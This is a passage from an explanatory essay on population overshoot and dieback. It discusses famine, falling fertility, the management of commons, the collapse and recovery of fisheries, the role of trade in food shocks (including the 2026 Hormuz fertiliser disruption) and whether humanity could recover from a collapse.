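None of these projections includes a food supply that could run out. They make it look likely that the population will peak without crashing if death rates keep improving, but they are not evidence that death rates will keep improving.

### What famine deaths show

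Famine has become much less deadly even as the population has grown, which suggests that food is not yet limiting human numbers. Alex de Waal estimates in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that famines killed almost a million people a year between 1870 and 1980, and roughly a tenth as many a year in the decades that followed. The deadliest famine of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people in China from 1959 to 1961, after the government forced farmers into communes and seized their grain based on inflated harvest reports.

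The decline in famine deaths has partly reversed. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that several hundred thousand civilians died in the Tigray region of Ethiopia between 2020 and 2022, many of them from hunger or lack of medical care. International monitors confirmed famine in part of Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025. Armed forces had blocked or restricted supplies in all three places, so these famines are better evidence of the effects of war than of a shortfall in the world's harvest.

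Chronic hunger kills more people than famine does. The World Health Organization links nearly half of all deaths of children under five to undernutrition, which comes to more than two million a year. But births now determine how fast the population grows. The world has about 132 million births and 62 million deaths a year. If nobody died of hunger, the population would grow by perhaps 73 million a year instead of 70 million.

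This evidence covers only the present, and today's harvests still depend heavily on fossil fuel.

### The argument of *After the Spike*

The American economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the world's population will peak within decades and then fall fast, and that the decline would make poverty and disease harder to overcome.

The fall would be fast because it compounds. If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is about three quarters the size of the one before, and the second is 44 per cent smaller than the original. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, followed the UN's projection to 2100 and then assumed that every country would move to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. In that scenario, births would fall from about 140 million a year to 20 million by 2345 and 10 million by 2445.

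Some researchers see no force that would stop the fall in fertility at two children per woman, because the average results from couples' separate choices about their own families. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children that women had over their lives has fallen below 1.9 at some point, and in none of them has it risen above 2 again. Policy has not helped much either. Romania banned abortion and made contraceptives almost impossible to get, but women there did not end up having more children over their lives.

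A common reply is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually outnumber everyone else. Geruso and Spears answer that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that many children raised in them leave. They cite a simulation in which a minority whose fertility stayed high took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

The record of 27 countries is weaker evidence than it seems. Low fertility has lasted only a few generations, and if countries copy one another, as Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found, the 27 are not independent tests. The same copying could spread a preference for larger families. Small differences in fertility also have large effects over centuries, and IIASA's scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. Spears and Geruso accept that they are describing a risk, though a long decline looks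 more likely than a return to growth.

In IIASA's central scenario, the population falls from about 10 billion in 2100 to 4.2 billion in 2300 because each generation has too few children to replace itself. This is a proportionally larger fall than England's after the Black Death, but it would not be a dieback, because it requires no rise in death rates at any age.

Fewer people may also produce fewer inventions, which matters if innovation is to replace the stocks that people are using up. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, estimates that low fertility would probably have a small negative effect on living standards, and that the effect would be slow to arrive. Because the United States can import ideas from elsewhere, his estimate may understate the effect of a worldwide decline in fertility.

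### Too late, and offset by consumption

World population will fall too slowly to do much about climate change. A country's population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement. Even if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the world in 2050 would have only about 7 per cent fewer people than the UN projects. Staying within the carbon budget for 2 degrees requires emissions to fall by about 4 per cent a year, so the smaller population would reduce emissions by less than two years of those cuts would. Geruso and Spears make the same point against people who welcome depopulation for the climate's sake.

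Ecological footprint estimates imply that one Earth could support about 4.8 billion people at today's average consumption. If the population in IIASA's central scenario declines steadily after 2100, it will take even longer to fall to that number, until about 2270.

Consumption per person may also rise faster than the population falls. If a population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year while consumption per person rises by 2 per cent, total consumption grows by about 1.5 per cent a year and doubles in less than 50 years. China's population began to shrink in 2022, but its carbon dioxide emissions still rose in 2023. Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010, and its emissions have fallen since 2013, mostly because it uses less energy and gets more of it from cleaner sources rather than because it has fewer people.

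Scarcity did not cause the fall in family size, so births will not necessarily fall faster if soil or groundwater runs low. Smaller families make a crash less likely, but they don't move the population towards its carrying capacity. For the next few decades, avoiding a crash depends much more on whether people limit their use of natural resources than on birth rates.

### Prices, owners and shared rules

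Owners have a reason to conserve a stock if they expect to sell it for more later. This incentive works reasonably well for oil in the ground, but less well for living things that grow slowly. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a company with sole rights to a whale population might still profit by killing them all. If the population grows by 3 per cent a year and money in the bank earns 5 per cent, the company makes more by killing the whales and banking the proceeds. The cost of finding the last few animals may protect some species.

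Stocks that nobody owns face a further problem, which the biologist Garrett Hardin described in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 10 but costs the group 30 in lost grass. The owner bears only 3 of that cost and so gains a net 7, while the group loses a net 20. If every herder keeps adding cows for this reason, they ruin the pasture even though they can all see it happening.

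The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided overusing a shared resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the village has kept its pastures productive for centuries. In the lasting cases Ostrom studied, people knew who had the right to use the resource and helped to make the rules. They also watched one another, or hired guards who answered to them, and punished first offences lightly.

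Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that communities with the features Elinor Ostrom had identified tended to manage shared resources successfully. Most of the cases were small, however. Nobody can watch everyone who burns coal the way people on Tikopia could see each other's gardens. Larger systems need agreements between governments, and governments can't easily punish one another.

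### Ozone and cod

The best-known success of this kind is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the treaty in 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole.

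The first version of the Montreal Protocol required only that countries halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments tightened it as the evidence improved. Members agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

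Canada's northern cod had no such rescue. Foreign trawlers had taken most of 1968's record catch of about 800,000 tonnes, and in 1977 Canada took control of the waters off Newfoundland out to 200 nautical miles. It had scientists, quotas and the power to keep foreign boats out of most of the fishing grounds. Officials meant to let boats take less than a fifth of the fishable cod each year, but scientists had overestimated the stock, and boats actually took at least twice the intended share.

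The error came partly from government scientists using trawlers' catch per hour to estimate the cod stock. That rate stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense schools and crews got better at finding them. Inshore fishers, who waited for cod to come to the coast, complained through the 1980s that their catches were shrinking. In 1989 the scientists revised their estimates and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes, but the minister, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000.

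In July 1992 the government closed the fishery. The spawning stock had fallen to around 1 per cent of its earlier size, and unusually cold water may have contributed to the decline. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. Ministers expected the closure to last two years, but the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024, and then only with a small quota. Nobody starved, because the government paid benefits and people could buy other food or move away.

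Atlantic cod did better in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia. Scientists there also warned of a collapse in the late 1980s, and the two governments cut the quota steeply for 1990, which badly hurt Norway's coastal towns. The stock recovered within a few years, helped by warmer water, and by about 2013 it was at a record high. It has since shrunk, and the governments have cut quotas again.

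In 2020, Ray Hilborn and colleagues found a similar difference across the world's fisheries. Stocks that scientists regularly assess, which supply about half of the world's catch, were growing on average. In regions with weaker management, boats fished about three times as hard and the stocks were about half as large. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization still classes about a third of the world's fish stocks as overfished.

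Cheap substitutes and a small number of producers made the ozone treaty much easier to agree than a fishing ban. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Norway had no substitute for cod either. Norway and Russia cut their catch as soon as they were warned. Canada compromised between the scientists' advice and the industry's needs, and set the quota for an already troubled stock at almost twice the recommended level. Canadian officials had also trusted a measure that reflected how well the trawlers were doing but was a poor guide to how many fish were left.

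Climate change combines features of both cases. Scientists measure the build-up of carbon dioxide directly, so nobody is being misled as the cod scientists were, and solar and wind power are increasingly cheap substitutes. But everyone uses fossil fuel, no country can keep others from using the air, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 has no penalties for governments that miss their targets. Emissions per person have barely changed since about 2012, although the total has continued to rise. Rees is therefore right that foresight has not yet reduced fossil fuel use, but it may have slowed its growth. The effects of delay will also last longer than they did in Newfoundland, because fish stocks can recover within decades of a fishery closing, while much of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for centuries.

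## Whether trade protects against a crash or spreads it

Trade is one of the clearest differences between people and a stranded herd. When Newfoundland's cod fishery closed, people there could still buy food, while the reindeer on St. Matthew Island had only what grew there. But trade also lets populations grow beyond what their own land can feed, and they may be in serious trouble if it stops.

### How trade lifts a local limit

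The scarcest resource sets a region's carrying capacity, K, so people can raise K by importing that one resource. Suppose that everyone needs both food and firewood, and that two neighbouring regions produce very different amounts of each every year:

| | Enough food for | Enough firewood for | People it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley alone | 10 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Upland alone | 2 million | 10 million | 2 million |
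| Both, trading freely | 12 million | 12 million | 12 million |

If the valley sends the upland food for 4 million people and gets back wood for 4 million, each region can support 6 million. Trade triples the number of people the two regions can support, although neither produces more than before. Catton made the same point in *Overshoot*.

These 12 million people are not in overshoot, because the fields and the forest renew themselves. If the upland mined coal instead of cutting wood, the extra capacity would last only as long as the coal.

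Even with renewable supplies, a war that closed the road would leave each region with 6 million people and the means to support only 2 million. Huge numbers could die even though their fields and forest were intact.

Trade can also spread a bad harvest. If the valley's crop halves, the two regions together have food for 7 million people. If their combined population has grown to 12 million, the upland goes hungry too, although its own harvest was normal. If their combined population is only 6 million, everyone can eat. Trade therefore protects people best when their population stays below the new limit. Malthus would have expected it to grow to that limit, but families today have become smaller even where food is plentiful.

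### Railways and famine in India

Eleven officially declared famines killed between 15 and 35 million people in India from 1861 to 1906, while the British were building a railway network there. Adam Smith had argued that free trade in grain would usually stop a drought from becoming a famine. Mahatma Gandhi thought that railways made famines more common, because people sold their grain to whichever market paid most.

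Trade could plausibly either protect against a crash or spread it. When the harvest fails in an isolated district, the price of grain rises. The higher price partly makes up for farmers' smaller crops but leaves labourers unable to buy food. Once a railway arrives, grain comes in from elsewhere and prices stay steady. Labourers can then buy food if they still have wages, but farmers have less to sell and get no higher price for it.

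Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, tested which effect was stronger. They rated 125 districts for every year from 1875 to 1919 on a scale from 0, for no shortage, to 3, for severe famine. They compared how strongly rainfall affected the rating in the same district before and after the railway arrived, allowing for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Before the railway, 30 centimetres less rain almost doubled the odds of a worse rating. Afterwards, the same shortfall raised the odds by about 11 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

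The railways could work this way because Indian famines were regional. A shortage in any one year rarely covered more than about a fifteenth of the country, so there was usually grain to spare somewhere else. Bullock carts moved grain 10 to 30 kilometres a day, while trains moved it about 600.

Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, extended the test to 239 districts and to records of prices, farm incomes and deaths. Their estimates imply these effects of 30 centimetres less rain:

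| | Before the railway | After the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a crop | 14% higher | Under 1% higher |
| Farm income in money | 24% lower | 42% lower |
| Farm income in what it could buy | 45% lower | 16% lower |
| Deaths from all causes | 3.6% higher | 0.6% higher |

The income figures are inconsistent. Once a district had a railway, drought hardly changed prices, so what farmers could buy should have fallen by about 42 per cent, like their money income, rather than by 16 per cent. Burgess and Donaldson estimated the price effect by comparing crops within the same district and year, so their estimate misses any change that affected all crops alike. But such a change could explain the gap only if prices fell by about 30 per cent in a drought, which is hard to believe.

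The result for deaths does not depend on the income figures and is more convincing. Famine should not increase deaths from plague, smallpox and accidents, and drought had no clear effect on these either before or after the railway. Drought did affect deaths from other causes, and the railway removed most of that effect. The percentages are small partly because the estimate averages over many dry years without famine, and because officials failed to record many deaths, probably most of all during famines.

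Donaldson, in *Railroads and the Raj*, found that real farm income rose by 18 per cent where the government built lines and did not change where it had surveyed and approved lines but never built them. This makes it less likely that districts with railways were improving for other reasons. Burgess and Donaldson acknowledge that trains may also have saved lives by moving people or money.

Railways may not have been the best use of the money. Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads* puts spending on railways at £226 million as of 1902, compared with £24 million on irrigation, which would have made crops less likely to fail. Trade also doesn't help people who can't afford food. Merchants kept exporting grain from Ireland during the potato famine.

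India's last major peacetime famine was in 1906, but two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943. Japan had captured Burma, which had supplied Bengal with rice, and the war effort had taken over much of the railway. A fungal disease had also damaged the rice crop. Historians disagree about how much each factor mattered, but the famine shows that a region can lose the protection of trade just when it needs it.

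### Two islands that lost their trading partner

The best-known communities that may have died out because trade stopped lived on Pitcairn and Henderson in the south-east Pacific, two of Polynesia's abandoned "mystery islands".

Henderson is a raised limestone island with little soil or fresh water, and could support only a few dozen people. Pitcairn is much smaller but fertile, and has excellent stone for tools. Mangareva, about 400 kilometres west of Pitcairn, had a larger population and plenty of pearl shell for fishhooks. The archaeologist Marshall Weisler used the chemistry of stone tools to trace their sources, and found that the three islands had traded for centuries. *The Settlement of Marginal Polynesia*, Weisler's 1994 study of Henderson, examines how voyages between islands sustained isolated populations. The voyages probably brought marriage partners as well as goods.

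In the simplest account, from a news release about Weisler's work, trade ended in about 1450, the people of both islands died out, and a Spanish expedition found the islands abandoned in 1606 (University of Queensland, 2005).

Molle and Hermann, in *Pitcairn before the Mutineers*, conclude that the loss of contact "cannot be the only cause" of the islands' abandonment. They agree that nobody has found Pitcairn stone on other islands from after 1450. But people stayed on Henderson until about 1600, making tools from local clam shells and fishhooks from a local shell, so they lasted about 150 years without imports. Nobody has dated the abandonment of Pitcairn. Archaeologists have carried out only one intensive project there, in the 1960s, and published only a preliminary report. Molle and Hermann think people may have stayed until the seventeenth or early eighteenth century.

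Several other causes are possible. The people of Henderson had hunted some of its birds to extinction. Pitcairn had lost part of its forest and soil, and it has little water in a drought. Nobody knows whether the last inhabitants died there or sailed away.

The long delay makes it unlikely that the islanders starved for lack of imports. It fits better with a shortage of marriage partners, since a few accidents at sea, or a generation with too few girls, can end a community of a few dozen. Dependence on Mangareva is a good explanation for the eventual failure of the settlement on Henderson, but only a possible one for Pitcairn. The *Bounty* mutineers and the Polynesians with them settled on Pitcairn in 1790, and their community survived 18 years without outside contact, so the island could feed people by itself.

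### The food shocks of 2022 and 2026

Countries depend on trade for food to very different degrees. Only about a sixth of the world's grain crosses a border (about a quarter of the wheat and a tenth of the rice). But Egypt imports around half of its wheat, and many African countries import nearly all of theirs. These figures understate the dependence, because a country that grows its own food may import the fertiliser for it.

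Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two countries supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports. In March the United Nations' index of food prices reached a record high. By December it was lower than before the invasion, because other exporters sold more and a deal with Russia reopened Ukraine's ports for a year.

High food prices hurt poor households far more than rich ones. If food prices rise by 20 per cent, a family that spends 60 per cent of its income on food needs another 12 per cent of its income to buy the same food, while a family that spends 10 per cent needs another 2 per cent. Poor families usually respond by eating cheaper food, selling possessions or taking children out of school, and most of them survive. The UN estimated that about 735 million people were undernourished in 2022, almost the same as in 2021.

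Some people did die where high prices coincided with another disaster. Somalia had bought most of its wheat from Russia and Ukraine, and in 2022 it was in a long drought. Researchers estimated 43,000 more deaths than usual that year. They could not say how many of these deaths cheaper wheat would have prevented, and the drought and years of war were probably the main causes.

The war on Iran that began in February 2026 has closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The International Food Policy Research Institute estimated that up to 30 per cent of the world's fertiliser trade had passed through it (bne IntelliNews, *Gulf war poses major threat to global fertiliser markets and food security*, 2026). By late October the Middle East's fertiliser exports had dropped by 70 per cent, according to Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war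 disrupts supplies* (2026).

Losing part of the trade in a good means losing a smaller share of its total supply, because some of the supply is never traded. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) cites an estimate that the Hormuz closure puts 29 per cent of the trade in urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser, at risk. Exports make up roughly 30 per cent of the world's urea supply, so about 9 per cent of the total is directly at risk. The true figure is probably higher, because some factories in South Asia make urea from Gulf gas. The loss is much larger for a country that buys most of its fertiliser from the Gulf.

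In April fertiliser prices reached their highest level since October 2022, but they rose far less than in 2021 and 2022, when, according to the World Bank, they jumped by more than 100 per cent and 55 per cent. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) found that nitrogen was returning to its pre-war price by September. Phosphate fertiliser was still scarce and expensive because sulphur was in short supply. Factories use sulphuric acid to turn phosphate rock into fertiliser, and nearly half of the world's sulphur trade had come through the strait. A country can therefore have plenty of phosphate rock and still run short of phosphate fertiliser, just as the valley had plenty of food and too little wood.

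Governments can make such shocks worse. When a country bans exports to keep prices low at home, buyers elsewhere compete for less. Subsidies can have a similar effect, because farmers shielded from the higher price keep buying as much fertiliser as before. Food Security Portal, a website run by IFPRI, suggested that such decisions could determine whether urea peaked at $700 or $900 a tonne. In 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within months despite a good world harvest, largely because India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted sales and importers rushed to buy.

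The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has not yet caused a shortage of grain. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be the second largest on record. But that harvest is only a partial test, because farmers had bought much of the fertiliser for it before prices rose. Any fertiliser they cannot afford now will affect the next harvest. In October the official in charge of a UN plan to ship fertiliser through the strait warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa if the United States and Iran did not agree to the plan within weeks (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis, UN official*, 2026). A month later the UN was still appealing to both governments and warning that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity (AFP, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through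 Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). How many people die will depend heavily on aid.

### Several harvests failing at once

Trade can make up for a bad harvest only if there is a good one somewhere else. If each of four exporting countries had a one-in-ten chance of a bad harvest each year, and their weather were unrelated, all four would have one in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But their weather is partly linked. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can bring drought to several farming regions in the same year, and a warmer climate raises the risk everywhere.

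In 2018 Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87 per cent of the world's exports, would all lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. It was close to zero in the recent climate, 7 per cent a year with 2 degrees Celsius of warming, and 86 per cent with 4 degrees. These figures assume that farmers do not switch to maize that tolerates more heat. They also apply only to maize, which people mostly feed to animals.

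Livestock act as a reserve. They eat more than a third of the world's grain, so people could make up for the loss of a tenth of the harvest by keeping fewer animals. The world also stores enough grain for three or four months, though China holds more than half of it. Getting these reserves to hungry people would depend on governments allowing exports and poor countries being able to pay.

In 2020 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, in which smoke would block sunlight and cool the climate for years. World production of the four main crops fell by up to 12 per cent in a single year, about four times the largest drop on record. In the first year, trade and stored grain made up for most of the loss. By the fifth, 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion had at least 20 per cent less wheat and maize, because exporting countries kept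 more of their harvests. In the simulation, trade protected people much better from a short shock than from a long one, though the model does not estimate deaths.

### Earth as an island

Diamond's comparison of Easter Island with the Earth is right in one respect, because the world as a whole cannot import land, water or a better climate. Each import is another country's export. In the example of the valley and the upland, trade raises the number of people the two regions can support from 4 million to 12 million, but no further. Britain could live partly on other countries' harvests in 1965, but not every country can do so at once.

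Bradshaw and colleagues similarly argue that trade redistributes limits without removing them, and cite the shocks of 2022 and 2026 as evidence. This is true of the world's total land and water, but trade also lets the same land support more people by matching one region's surplus to another's shortage. A world that stopped trading would have a lower K than it has now.

The comparison also leaves out the Earth's greater size and variety. The Earth has about 900,000 times as much land as Easter Island. A drought on the island could affect every garden at once, but no drought on record has ruined harvests on every continent. The world can therefore spread risk between regions in a way that a small island can't.

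Sunlight reaches the Earth from outside, as it reached Easter Island, but the islanders could use it for little except growing plants, while people today can also turn it into electricity and use that to make fertiliser. The Earth's surface receives as much energy from the sun in about two hours as people use in a year. But sunlight doesn't supply phosphorus or refill an aquifer within a farmer's lifetime, so the Earth is still like an island in its supplies of phosphorus and groundwater.

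A closely connected world is more vulnerable than scattered islands in one respect. People went on living on Mangareva after the last inhabitants left Henderson, but if most countries depend on the same few exporters and shipping routes, one failure can affect them all. They can reduce that risk and keep most of the benefits of trade by storing more grain and buying from more suppliers.

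## Whether humanity could recover from a dieback

If humanity overshot and died back as some herds have, the survivors might rebuild, live on without modern industry, or die out. Writers on the long-term future think it matters enormously which of these would happen.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. He put disasters from which humanity could eventually recover in a separate class, however terrible. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction.

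If humanity survived for another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and 10 million people were born each year, there would be ten trillion future births. That is more than a thousand times the number of people alive today, even though it assumes less than a tenth of the present number of births a year. A dieback that killed nine people in ten and ended in recovery would leave almost all of those future lives possible, while extinction would prevent them all. Some philosophers reject this comparison because they think people who are never born lose nothing. On their view, each outcome is bad mainly because of the deaths and suffering of people who do exist.

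Humanity could recover without returning to eight billion people, since small families may shrink the population far below that while people stay rich. Bostrom worried about a future in which people survive but never regain modern technology, which he called a "crunch". He thought this was much less likely than sudden extinction, and worth a closer look only if technological progress slowed substantially.

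Population size alone could recover fairly quickly. A population that had lost 90 per cent of its people would need about 460 years to return to its former size if it grew by 0.5 per cent a year, and about 115 years at 2 per cent. England's population took some 250 years to recover from the Black Death, partly because plague kept returning.

### Why a small remnant can die out

The last 42 reindeer on St. Matthew Island, with probably no fertile male and little lichen left, had almost no chance of recovering. Small groups are also more vulnerable to chance. By chance alone, a group of ten will have at most one member of one sex about one time in 50, while a group of 100 will have fewer than 30 of either sex less than one time in 10,000.

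Some human communities this small have recovered and others have not. The few dozen people of Henderson Island disappeared, but Easter Island's population has grown from 111 in 1877 to several thousand, with the help of immigration and imported food.

Humanity as a whole would be much harder to wipe out. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. She thought extinction within about a generation was unlikely even in the last case, which would leave 800,000 survivors. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors.

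She estimated that 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex, would have the genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Survivors could live on leftover food for one to ten years while they learned to produce their own. Some would fail, like the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, who starved in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and many of them would know how to keep feeding themselves.

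Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought that killed one group would miss others. Rodriguez imagined 8 million survivors, about one person in a thousand, living in separate groups that each had a 99 per cent chance of dying out. With n groups, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
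| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Larger groups look more dangerous here only because there are fewer of them. It is hard to believe that a million people would have a 99 per cent chance of dying out.

The calculation assumes that groups survive or die out independently of one another, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that no group could survive, the chance of extinction with 800 groups would rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100, and dividing the survivors into more groups would hardly lower it.

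An overshoot dieback would differ from the catastrophes Rodriguez considers. A pandemic leaves full warehouses behind, but a population that ran short of food would already have emptied them, and the survivors would have to live on what the land still produced each year. Even so, the lowest estimate of the Earth's long-term capacity that Rees cites is 100 million people, which is 100,000 times the upper end of Rodriguez's range for a viable population. Damaged land can still feed a smaller population. Reindeer multiplied again on St. Paul even after an earlier herd had stripped its lichens, and people can eat far more kinds of food than reindeer can.

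In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill accepts that 7 to 10 degrees of warming would do enormous harm to tropical countries, but finds it hard to see how this could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation (quoted in Schliesser, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, 2022). He thinks farmers could adapt and cooler regions would suffer much less. He also notes that most research covers warming of less than five degrees, so this is a judgement about conditions scientists have hardly studied. Because his claim is only about direct collapse, it also leaves out wars that hunger and migration might start.

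Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, and gave the same figure for other environmental damage. These are rough personal judgements, and they are compatible with a much larger chance of a dieback that kills billions but from which humanity recovers.

### What life might be like for the survivors

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, thinks that past collapses often left ordinary people better off. His *Aeon* essay *The rewards of ruin* relies largely on evidence from skeletons, because taller people have usually eaten better and been ill less often. Men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the region's Bronze Age empires fell. Under the Roman Empire, Italians were about 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if an earlier trend had continued. After the empire fell, people in continental Europe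 grew taller and had healthier teeth.

Kemp gives several reasons. Ancient states often taxed farmers in grain, so when the tax collectors stopped coming, families kept more food and ate more meat. People who left the cities caught fewer diseases. Where the population had fallen, workers could demand better pay, as they did after the Black Death.

Skeletons from after a collapse are evidence about the survivors and their descendants, and cannot show how many people died. Taller newcomers may also have raised the average height in some places. Kemp thinks historians have often exaggerated the deaths by including people who may only have moved away. In Syria's recent civil war, about 20 times as many people fled their homes as died. But Kemp's cases are societal collapses, and few, if any, followed a proven overshoot. Farmers who had lost their soil would benefit much less from no longer paying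 taxes.

Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be so mild. His "Somalia-Denmark rule" is that the more a state helps its citizens, and the more they rely on it, the worse things get when it falls. After Somalia's government fell in 1991, most measures of living standards improved, and by more than in neighbouring countries. However, a famine killed more than 200,000 people in the first years. By Kemp's rule, Danes would fare worse if their state fell, because it does far more for them.

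Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that a global collapse would probably be long-lasting and worse than any before it. He gave three reasons in The Guardian's *'Self-termination is most likely'* (2025). Elites fighting to regain power would have nuclear weapons. Most people now do specialised work and could not easily go back to farming or hunting. The threats are also worse than those of the past.

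His point about specialised work matters most for recovery, and it partly conflicts with Rodriguez's optimism. Subsistence farmers are the people best able to feed themselves without modern industry, but most live in the tropics, where MacAskill expects extreme warming to do the most harm.

### Whether a second industrial revolution would need coal

Bostrom included resource depletion among the causes of a crunch because it could stop people from rebuilding. If some other disaster destroyed modern technology, the survivors might find that earlier generations had already taken the most accessible coal, oil and ores. He added that a good record of today's technology would make rebuilding easier.

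In a 2015 essay for *Aeon*, Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist who has written a book on how to rebuild civilisation, asked whether anyone could have tested wasteful early steam engines without readily mined coal (extract in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels*, 2016). Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned less than 1 per cent of its fuel's energy into useful work. It was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, and engineers spent decades improving it before engines were efficient enough to use widely elsewhere.

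Industry also needs very high temperatures. Another extract, in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, explains that concentrated sunlight can make steam but would struggle to heat a blast furnace. People would have to burn something, but not necessarily a fossil fuel. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, notes that some ironworks in Brazil run on charcoal from plantations.

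Charcoal takes a lot of land to produce. Britain burned roughly 50 million tonnes of coal in 1850. If woodland yields 5 tonnes of dry wood per hectare each year, getting the same heat from wood would have taken about 16 million hectares, which is 70 per cent of the island, or about 0.8 hectares per person. But if a dieback killed nine people in ten, the world's 4 billion hectares of forest would come to almost 5 hectares for each survivor. Much of it would be far from where people lived, and wood is bulky to move. Still, a small population could run an early industrial economy on wood much more easily than crowded Britain could have.

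Around a trillion tonnes of known coal reserves also remain, more than a century's supply at the present rate of mining. Britain mined roughly 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, about as much as the world now mines in three months. It is unclear how much of the remaining coal people could reach without modern machines. Ord thinks abandoned mines would make coal easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century, although many would flood once the pumps stopped. He also points out that survivors could reforge iron from the ruins instead of smelting it from ore.

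MacAskill (2022) expects civilisation to recover from a collapse unless people have used up all the fossil fuels, and he notes that Dartnell thought industrialising without them would be difficult. According to Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), MacAskill wants people to leave oil and gas in the ground in case a future society loses the knowledge it would need to go straight to renewable energy.

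Knowledge may matter more than fuel for rebuilding industry. Survivors with a few textbooks, or a broken generator to copy, could make electricity from falling water without repeating the century of work on steam engines. Countries that industrialised after Britain did so faster, partly because they could copy it. But the industrial revolution happened only once, whereas people invented farming independently in several places, so there is little historical evidence of how likely an industrial revolution would be to happen again.

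A lack of fuel would hinder recovery most in the kind of collapse Catton expected, because fuel would already be scarce before the dieback. If climate damage caused the dieback before fuel ran short, survivors would have more coal left, but burning it to rebuild would add to the warming.

### Models of civilisations on other planets

In *The Anthropocene Generalized* (2018), the astrophysicist Adam Frank, with Carroll-Nellenback and other colleagues, modelled overshoot and dieback in imaginary civilisations on other planets. They used linked equations like those in Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island. One describes a population that grows faster by using its planet's resources, and another describes the planet, which deteriorates as the population uses them. This deterioration lowers the planet's carrying capacity (K). More complex versions add a second, less harmful source of energy,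 and feedbacks that can make the deterioration run away.

The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes. In the best one, the population and the temperature both level off. In a "die-off", the population falls quickly from its peak and settles at a fraction of it. In a "collapse", it drops steeply towards zero. In the fourth, people switch to cleaner energy and conditions seem to stabilise, but the switch comes too late and the population still collapses.

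In some of the die-offs, the population fell by 90 per cent before it stabilised, as Frank explained in Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene*. He doubted that a complex technological civilisation could survive such a loss. The model can't be used to test this, because it tracks population size but has no equation for knowledge or institutions.

Live Science's *Climate Change Killed the Aliens, and It Will Probably Kill Us Too* reported that three of the four outcomes ended in apocalypse. The outcomes need not be equally common, so this doesn't make an apocalypse 75 per cent likely. How often each occurs depends on the values researchers choose for the equations, and nobody has observed another civilisation that could be used to estimate those values. Frank agrees that the model can't predict what will happen on any particular planet, and says nobody knows where the Earth stands among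 the outcomes.

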